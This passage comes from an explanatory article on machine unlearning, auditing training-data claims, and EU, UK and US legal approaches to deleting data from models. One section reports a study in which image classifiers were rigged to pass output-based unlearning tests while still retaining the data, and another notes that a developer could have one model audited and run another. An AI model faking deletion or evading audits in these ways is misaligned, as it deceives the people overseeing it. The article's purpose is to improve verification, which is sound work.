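The contrast between the two groups is probably real, but it is smaller than the figures suggest. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested the image methods without proofs on 4,500 single images and model clipping on six large batches, because each setup gave the auditor the best chance of detecting something. There are only 20 ways to choose three of six batches, so by the paper's formula, even 100 runs of perfect guesses would have given model clipping a minimum of only about 3.2. The test also gave a minimum of about zero when model clipping was set to guarantee only that ε was at most 100,000, which is no protection. A low result is therefore weak evidence that a guarantee holds, although a high one can refute it.

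### A test that perfect deletion failed

Most outsiders can't rerun the training, so they often use a membership test. If the test's AUC is near 0.5, meaning it can't distinguish the deleted records from records the model never saw, they conclude that the model has forgotten the deleted records. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) first tried this test on models that had certainly never trained on the deleted records. They fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 records, then fine-tuned fresh copies on only 800 of them. A fair test should give the fresh copies an AUC of about 0.5 on the other 200.

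| Records | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| Books | 0.122 | 0.257 |

With the books, the test would have rejected a perfect deletion. The comparison records came from a different group of books, so the test was partly detecting that difference. When Gulati and Wunder took unused comparison records from the same group as the deleted ones, the AUC for Qwen rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They didn't repeat this check on Llama.

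They then tested three families of approximate methods on the abstracts with Llama, where the test was fair. To pass, a method had to bring the AUC to between 0.45 and 0.55 and change the loss on the deleted records at least half as much as retraining did. It also had to leave the retained records nearly unaffected and raise perplexity by no more than 10%. Retraining passed in all three runs, but no tested setting of the approximate methods did.

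Four of the seven gradient ascent settings would have passed the membership test alone, because their average AUC was in the accepted range. They failed the requirement to keep the model useful, because their average perplexity on the retained records had risen by a factor of between 13 and 49 million. Gulati and Wunder tested only small models and particular settings, so other versions of these methods might still pass.

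### Evidence that a provider can fake or explain away

A provider can also rig a model to pass the tests. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) made image classifiers answer as if they had unlearned the images, while the models' internal processing of the images stayed the same. These fakes passed output-based tests in 97.0% of cases for requests to delete a whole category of images, and in 97.7% for requests to delete individual images.

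Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the internal values of the old and new models as they process the deleted images, with similar retained images as a control. This method was correct in 98.9% of cases for categories and 94.9% for individual images. It is a clear improvement, but the verifier has to trust that the values come from the model the provider actually uses. A change in the values also shows only that the new model processes the images differently, not that it retains nothing from them.

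Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, consider what evidence an honest provider could give. They compare the probabilities that the old and new models assign to each token of an answer:

gap = average over the answer's tokens of [log p(old model) − log p(new model)]

If the old model gave "14 May" a probability of 0.9 and the new one gives it 0.001, the gap in log probability is log 900, or about 6.8, treating the date as a single token. A method is *auditable* in their sense if this gap clearly separates deleted answers from retained ones. Of the eleven methods they tested on facts about invented authors, three were not auditable. None of the eleven was auditable and also made the model forget the deleted facts, preserved the others, and hid from outsiders which facts had been deleted.

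This kind of auditability is weak evidence of deletion. A model that has only learned to refuse can have a large gap, because it no longer gives the old answer. Retraining without the deleted data can also leave almost no gap. For example, if the company retrains without memo 1 while memo 2 remains, the date stays about as probable as before.

The proposed solution has the same limitation. Tiwary and colleagues train the new model further to widen the gap where it is too small, then let the original model draft each answer. A filter discards drafts with a large gap. This brought forgetting close to the level of a retrained model, but the system still runs on the original weights. B's managers would have a filter protecting the launch date, and anyone who got hold of the original weights could remove that filter.

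Deletion can also leave traces that reveal what someone wanted removed. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) studied four unlearning methods on 258 models and identified deleted examples with up to 99% accuracy. If the company's model became evasive about the middle of May, an employee might guess that someone had tried to delete data about that period.

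### Recovering what a model seemed to forget

Standard tests of unlearning use plain questions about the deleted material. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft checked whether varied questioning gives the same result. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on details of 200 invented authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of those authors. *Forget quality* measures how closely the model's behaviour on the deleted facts matches that of a model that never learned them, with 1 as the best score. The *recovery rate* is the share of 320 varied attempts in which another model judged that the answer had leaked.

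| Method | Forget quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Only 2.95% of answers to plain questions translated into seven other languages counted as leaks, though under a different measure. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes the result as a gap between a model seeming to forget information and that information being hard to recover.

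The recovery rates are probably too high. The judge counted an answer as a leak if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who checked ten answers agreed with the judge on only seven, and two of the other three were false answers that the judge had counted as leaks. Gupta and colleagues also give no recovery rate for a model that never learned the facts. Such a model might well guess one of the recovered facts, that an author with the surname Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The small drop from 87.5% to between 73% and 84% is still worrying, but without that comparison it is hard to say how much of what remains came from the deleted data.

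An Anthropic study published in November 2026 gives stronger evidence, because the researchers looked inside the models. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), they examined 23 models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about computer security. Some scored close to 25% on questions with four options, as they would by guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In a few models, restoring several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again.

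Recovering deleted knowledge from a model doesn't always prove that the knowledge was still there. Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put a lot of new information into the model and may reteach it the material. One way to avoid this is to retrain the model on some of the deleted facts and test it on others that can't be worked out from them. 新智元 recounts a 2024 experiment of this kind in which accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, a result that relearning the tested facts can't explain.

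*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* compared models before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. Across several models, datasets and methods, it found that permanently removing only the intended information "remains exceptionally challenging". For now, a company that must be sure the data is gone should retrain the model without it, or return to a checkpoint saved before training on it, instead of relying on an approximate method.

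### B's launch date after both memos are gone

Suppose the company does retrain from scratch without the two memos, under an auditor's supervision. The deletion is exact, but an employee cleared only for A could still get the date from the new model if it remains somewhere else:

| What remains | Why deleting the memos doesn't help |
|---|---|
| An email in A's folder that mentions the date | The email is in the retain set |
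| A file that puts the launch 30 days after a trade fair, and another with the fair's date | The model may combine them |
| A plan that says "the second Thursday in May" | A search for "14 May" doesn't find it |
| Conversations written by the old model, now used as training data | They may repeat the date |

None of these cases violates the definition of exact unlearning. The retrained reference would give the date too, and exact unlearning only requires the new model to match that reference. A certified method with ε = 0 would be no better. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025) describes such mismatches between technical methods and policy aims as fundamental. B's managers asked for a fact to be removed, but the company removed two files. Removing files can leave a fact in the model, since Sindlinger and colleagues' models still got some facts right without the sentences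 that stated them.

Other models may also hold the date. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model to imitate an old one. If the company had distilled the original model into a small chatbot, retraining the original would leave the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot never trained on either memo, so searching its training files for them would find nothing. A label passed on from the original model's checkpoint would show that the company has to replace the chatbot too.

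Distillation can also help with removal. A developer can damage a model until it seems to have lost the unwanted knowledge, then distil what is left into a fresh model. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* reports that enough damage seems to be necessary for this to work but doesn't guarantee it. According to the post, it is probably impossible to get the effect of retraining without the computation that retraining takes, at least until the largest models are sparse and researchers can fully interpret them. This fits the results for approximate methods, though one set of experiments can't show what future methods will do.

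### Whether tracing has to succeed first

Approximate deletion methods try to calculate what a file did to the model and undo it. They need much the same estimate as an influence function, so they have the same errors, as the minimum ε of 142.5 shows.

To retrain or rewind the model, the company doesn't need that estimate. It only needs to know which files went into which checkpoint, and it can look that up in ordinary records. Taint labels, which couldn't explain any individual answer, are precise enough to identify the last checkpoint that contains nothing from B.

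Without more precise tracing, the safe choice is to remove all 300 of B's files, but B's own staff would then lose a model trained on their project. More precise tracing would let the company remove only the files that contain or imply the date. To find those files, the company should again rely more on keyword searches than on influence scores, and also search for any events connected with the launch.

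The company can check for leftovers by asking the retrained model about B's launch many times and comparing its answers with those of the pretrained model, which never saw any of the company's files. If the retrained model gives 14 May noticeably more often, the most likely explanation is that some remaining file contains or implies the date, and the company has to search and retrain again.

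## What regulators, courts and security officers can establish

The company's security officer can read every file, question the people who built the model and have it retrained. Few others who need an answer about restricted data can do any of this. A publisher may have only a chatbot's outputs, and a regulator may have little beyond the documents a developer hands over. They all have to decide how far to believe the developer, who usually makes one of three claims.

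### Three claims and the evidence for them

The claim **"We never trained on this data"** has to cover every stage of training, including the training of the pretrained model the developer started from and any synthetic data written by an older model. Finding a planted canary in the model's output, or a long passage that existed only in the restricted files, would refute it. To support it, the developer needs a complete list of the data it did use. The claim can be true but misleading if the model trained on a near-copy of the file.

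**"This output owes nothing to it"** is a claim about how the model compares with one trained without the data, and that second model may not exist. If the data was part of joint training, the claim is strictly false, because the data changed the weights. A more useful claim is that the output would have been about as likely without the data. Retraining can test this, but attribution scores can't yet, because nobody knows how often they are wrong on the largest models.

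A developer who says "We have removed it" could mean that they erased the stored files, changed the weights or blocked some answers. The strongest version of the claim is that the model now behaves like a reference model retrained without the data. If testers can recover a distinctive passage from the model that no retained file contains, that claim is false. Failing to recover the passage proves little, because the test may have missed it.

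In the table, each column adds a kind of access to the ones before it.

| Claim | Outputs only | Weights | Training data | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We never trained on this data" | Can refute it with a canary or a long match, but can't confirm it | Makes refuting it easier, because a tester can calculate a text's probability directly | Can confirm it if the list of files is complete | Can check that the listed files really produce these weights |
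| "This output owes nothing to it" | A long, distinctive match is strong evidence against it | Can settle it if the data has its own expert, which a tester can switch off | Can show whether another file contains the same information | Can measure how much likelier the data made the output |
| "We have removed it" | Can refute it by extraction | Can also reveal suppressed answers | Can show where else the information remains | Can confirm it by repeating the deletion under supervision |

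Claimants in court often have only the first kind of access. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, sued Google, alleging that it had trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the company's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice that "nothing supports the assumption" about training, but accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer questions (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He recommended that the court declare the questions about training inadmissible, partly for lack of evidence (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The opinion, delivered on 3 November, does not bind the court.

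Retrieval was easier to show than training. A chatbot that summarises yesterday's news must have fetched it from somewhere, but if the article is two years old, the model could have been trained on the original, on a copy from another site, or on neither.

When nobody can prove a claim either way, the result depends on who has to prove it. The publisher Like Company had to give some reason to think that Google had trained on its articles. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company that handles personal data must be able to show that it complies. A security officer can go further and treat a model as carrying the security labels of everything it trained on until someone proves otherwise. This is safer than waiting for evidence of a leak, but it means that even a developer with nothing to hide benefits from keeping good records.

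### Records made during training

A *data manifest* lists every file used in training, ideally with its source and access rule. To make later edits detectable, the developer can calculate a *cryptographic hash* of each file, a short string that changes completely if one character of the file changes. In practice, nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. The developer can also hash the whole list and deposit the resulting string with an auditor before training starts.

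The hash shows that the list hasn't changed, but not that it was complete. Searching the list for memo 1 would also miss a forwarded copy with a new greeting, because that copy has a different hash. An auditor who wants to know whether B's launch date was in the data needs the files themselves.

A training log records which files each step used and the hash of each checkpoint. If the developer signs the entries digitally and an outsider timestamps them, nobody can change them later without detection. But a valid signature doesn't show that an entry was true when the developer signed it.

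An auditor can test a log by replaying part of the run, starting from one checkpoint and training on the listed files up to the next. If the developer secretly added memo 1 to that stretch, the weights normally won't match. Replaying everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the auditor has to sample. If a fraction f of the stretches is false and the auditor replays k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is about

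1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If an auditor replays ten of a run's 1,000 stretches, a developer who falsified 100 stretches has a 65% chance of being caught, while one who falsified a single stretch has a 1% chance. A single stretch could easily hold two memos, so sampling is much better at detecting a large hidden dataset than a small secret. Forging, which substitutes batches with nearly the same average gradient, could defeat even a full replay.

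Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term *proof-of-training-data* for any procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier of what data produced a set of weights. The developer hands over the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints. Two of the paper's ideas bear on restricted data:

- The developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. This makes forging harder, because a forger needs to choose freely which examples go into each batch.
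- The verifier looks for temporary overfitting, since a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen. Suppose memo 1 has a loss of 3.1 at one checkpoint, 2.4 at the next and 2.8 at the one after, while similar unseen memos stay near 3.1 throughout. The model very probably trained on memo 1, or a close copy, between the first two checkpoints.

The second idea is a membership test with better evidence, because the verifier can check for traces of the data before they fade. In experiments, the procedures caught every known attack on an earlier method that relied on replaying training. Small undisclosed additions to the data are still a problem, and a verifier can test for memo 1 only after suspecting that it was used.

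Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the tolerance for hardware differences that helps a forger. They had the developer record certain rounding decisions so that an auditor could reproduce the weights exactly. This worked across three types of graphics processor on models with up to 117 million weights. The method still wouldn't reveal that a log entry named memo 2 in place of an identical memo 1.

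A training run can also be checked without replaying it, by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows a verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing the data in it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that did this for an image model with 10 million weights. Generating the proofs took 15 minutes per training step, so a run of 1,000 steps would need more than ten days of proving. That is far too slow for a large language model, but the method would in principle suit a classified setting, because the verifier never has to see the files.

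| Record | What it shows | What a dishonest developer could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest hashed before training | Nobody has changed the list since | Files left off the list, or restricted facts inside listed files |
| Signed and timestamped log | Who recorded each step, and when | Entries that were false from the start |
| Replay of sampled stretches | The listed data reproduces those stretches | A few files used in other stretches, or forged batches |
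| Proof-of-training-data with a committed seed | Also that the developer did not choose the batches to fit the weights | Small additions that nobody thinks to test for |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The committed data produced these weights | What the data contains and where it came from |

None of these records shows which model customers are using, so a developer could have one model audited and run another. The auditor also needs to compare the audited weights with those on the live servers, which requires physical access or hardware that can reliably report what it is running.

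### Data protection law and trained models

Suppose memo 2 also says that project B's manager will be away in June for an operation. Unlike the launch date, the information about the operation is personal data. If the manager asks the company to delete it, Article 17 of the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay" on any of several grounds, for example if the company processed the data unlawfully or no longer needs it. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal claims. The article clearly applies to the stored memo, but it doesn't mention trained models. Its application to the weights depends on whether they contain personal data.

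Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that a large language model doesn't store personal data at all. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, did not accept this as a general rule. Its Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the Irish regulator's request, leaves the decision to be made case by case. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

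1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by statistical methods;
2. that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not.

In judging this, a regulator has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The Opinion doesn't specify what probability is insignificant. If a model reveals the manager's operation in 1% of answers to some prompt, that is surely too often, because people can ask repeatedly. Whether one answer in ten million is too often would depend on how many people are likely to ask. Releasing the weights also gives outsiders more ways to extract the information, which a regulator would need to consider.

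Regulators should look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and any tests against extraction and membership inference. They should also look at the documentation, because tests on a finished model can rarely show that something is absent. A developer whose records don't support its claim that the model is anonymous may fail its duty to demonstrate compliance. If the model is not anonymous and the developer trained it unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to delete the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, it can order deletion of the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate.

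The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws, could have changed the first step of this analysis. Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that the proposals of 19 November 2025 would narrow and clarify the meaning of "personal data". Under the proposed test, whether information counted as personal would depend on who held it. A company might then argue that weights are not personal data in its hands because it has no reasonable way to identify anyone from them.

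That part has met strong resistance from member states. A Council draft dated 20 February 2026 removed the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The digital rights group EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the compromise text of 21 May deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, including this one, and that the proposal was still before the Council in June. Negotiators had reached a provisional agreement on the separate part covering AI rules on 7 May. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) reports that Korff, a law professor, warned in October that attempts to revive the definition were continuing. For now, a developer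 should plan on the existing definition.

Regulators have put much of their effort into stages before deletion. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission their lead regulator in the EU. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes a voluntary process in which the Commission tries to influence products before companies start processing people's data. The report's observations on AI have headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for erasure. Early intervention can still spare a company a difficult deletion later.

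In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced in October that ten developers had changed their practices or promised to. SC Media UK's *UK privacy watchdog secures AI company commitments on data protection* names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. They agreed to be more open, to make it easier for people to use their rights, and to assess their own safeguards more rigorously. The ICO is investigating X.AI separately.

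The examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* concern company documents. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, and Apple will describe its exclusion filters and the purposes of its training data. Such documents help people find out what a company says it does, but they are not evidence of what any model retained. The ICO acknowledged that "current foundation model training practices present technical challenges" for complying with the law, so it may have to enforce a duty that developers don't yet know how to meet. It is raising the issue with the government.

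### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission has taken the blunter approach of requiring companies to delete models built from improperly obtained or used data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data it had harvested from Facebook users, along with any algorithms that originated from that data, in whole or in part. A 2021 order required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo weight-loss app had unlawfully collected from children. A 2023 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models derived from images of its customers.

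These orders work like a taint label. A model falls under the Everalbum order if the company developed it even partly with the data, and the FTC doesn't have to show that the data influenced any output or that anyone could extract it. The European Board's test for anonymity is closer to a test for memorisation, because it concerns what someone could get out of the model. A model could therefore be anonymous under the Board's test and still have to be destroyed under an order like Everalbum's.

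Deleting the whole model avoids most of the difficulty of checking partial deletion. Everalbum had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement, and a false statement could lead to a perjury charge. A company under such an order still has to find every copy, and a broadly worded order might also cover models distilled from the original.

Taken literally, any taint rule would condemn a general-purpose language model trained on trillions of tokens because of a single unlawfully collected record. The systems in the FTC's cases were narrower, and the data was central to them. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid settled, so no court decided how far the FTC's orders could go. An order against a large language model would be much harder to justify if the restricted data were a tiny and replaceable part of its training.

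### Munich and London on what a model contains

Copyright courts have had to decide more directly whether a model contains its training data. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine songs. The parties agreed that OpenAI had trained on them, and ChatGPT reproduced them in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were too long and complex for chance to explain the match.

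The court concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model" (translation from datenrecht.ch's *LG München Vervielfältigung bei einer reproduzierbaren Memorisierung in einem LLM*). In its view, the technical details of how the model held them were irrelevant. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court also refused to apply the German exception for text and data mining. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

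A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a seemingly opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge wrote that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", in a passage that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes. She regarded the weights as the product of patterns and features learned in training.

The German and UK rulings dealt with different evidence and legal arguments, although Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* presents them as a conflict. Faegre Drinker (2025) points out that Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion stored copies. Getty argued instead that the weights were an "infringing copy" under British law because making them in the UK would have infringed copyright. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty had also withdrawn its claim about the training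 itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The London judge therefore did not have to weigh anything like the reproduced lyrics in the German case.

The research on memorisation suggests that neither result holds for all training data. One Llama model had memorised almost all of *1984* but very little of most other books. Whether a model contains a work therefore depends on the model and the work, and a court's finding about nine songs applies only to those songs.

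Critics of the Munich ruling object that the evidence came only from outputs. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, the court had to assume what those outputs revealed about the weights. In *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, Okoń finds that most scholars treat memorisation as reproduction. A minority, including Leistner and Antoine, argue that it can't be reproduction because nobody can identify a particular work within the parameters.

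The minority's objection is weaker than it sounds, because we can calculate that the model gives a song's lyrics a far higher probability than comparable unseen lyrics without knowing which weights store them. The point about outputs is stronger for short or common phrases, which a model can produce by generalising. The court's inference was sound for whole lyrics, provided the chatbot did not fetch them from the web when asked.

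The same court extended its reasoning to music in July 2026, in *GEMA v Suno*. Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs. According to Conventus Law, the court reasoned that repeating an identical prompt did not steer the model, because the probabilities stay the same. Once the court had ruled out chance and steering, it needed only one output per work. The court was right that repetition doesn't change the model, but more tries make a chance match more likely, which matters for a short melody but not for a page of text. Suno had offered no other explanation for the outputs, which made the court's inference easier.

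The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also loses some detail. The comparison is fair for songs the model reproduces, but it would be misleading for a training set as a whole, because a JPEG holds a version of the entire picture, whereas a large model can store only a tiny part of its training data.

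Both of the 2025 cases are under appeal. *GEMA v OpenAI* is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, and MLex expects the argument to centre on memorisation (*OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*). Getty got permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". It was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty argues that an infringing copy needn't involve an actual copy, so the appeal may leave open whether models store works.

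### Filters or retraining

If a court or regulator finds that a model contains someone's data, it has to decide what the developer must do. One side holds that it is proportionate to require output filters and a reasonable attempt at unlearning. The second part of Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues for duties based on negligence. Providers would have to remove duplicates from training data, use filters and unlearning, and act on complaints, while a user who deliberately extracted a copied text would bear the main responsibility for it.

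There are good reasons for this view. Most of the harm happens when someone sees the data, and a filter can prevent that within hours. Retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars, and the new model may still output the same fact if it appears on another web page. A strict rule might also lead companies to refuse requests on other grounds or to stop offering models where the rule applies.

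The opposing view is that a duty to delete data requires removing it from the model itself, so a developer must retrain the model or withdraw it. A filter leaves the data in the weights, where a thief, a careless employee or a later owner could get at it. If the developer has published the weights, users can run them without the filter. Approximate unlearning is not a dependable substitute either, since researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge from many models. Article 17 gives this view some support. It mentions the cost of implementation only when requiring a company that made data public to tell others about an erasure request, not when stating the company's own duty to erase.

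The Munich court took a position somewhere between the two. Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court* reports that the court accepted that removing data from a trained model is hard, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. The article suggests that providers might comply by using filters, obtaining licences or retraining future versions. Under a rule like this, the developer bears the consequences of training on data that it can't easily remove.

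The cost of retraining is a weaker objection when a developer handles requests together. If retraining costs $10 million and covers 50,000 requests, the cost is $200 per request. Developers also replace their models regularly, so they could filter the data from outputs immediately, leave it out of the next model and retire the old one by a fixed date. This seems proportionate for an ordinary personal detail that already appears on public websites, as long as the deadline is binding.

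A filter is not enough to protect the name of a covert source or a patient's records if outsiders might get hold of the model's weights. In that case, the developer should withdraw the model immediately and either go back to a clean checkpoint or retrain. Whether or not a filter is enough, a developer that has only installed one should say that it is blocking the data, because it would be false to say that it has removed the data.
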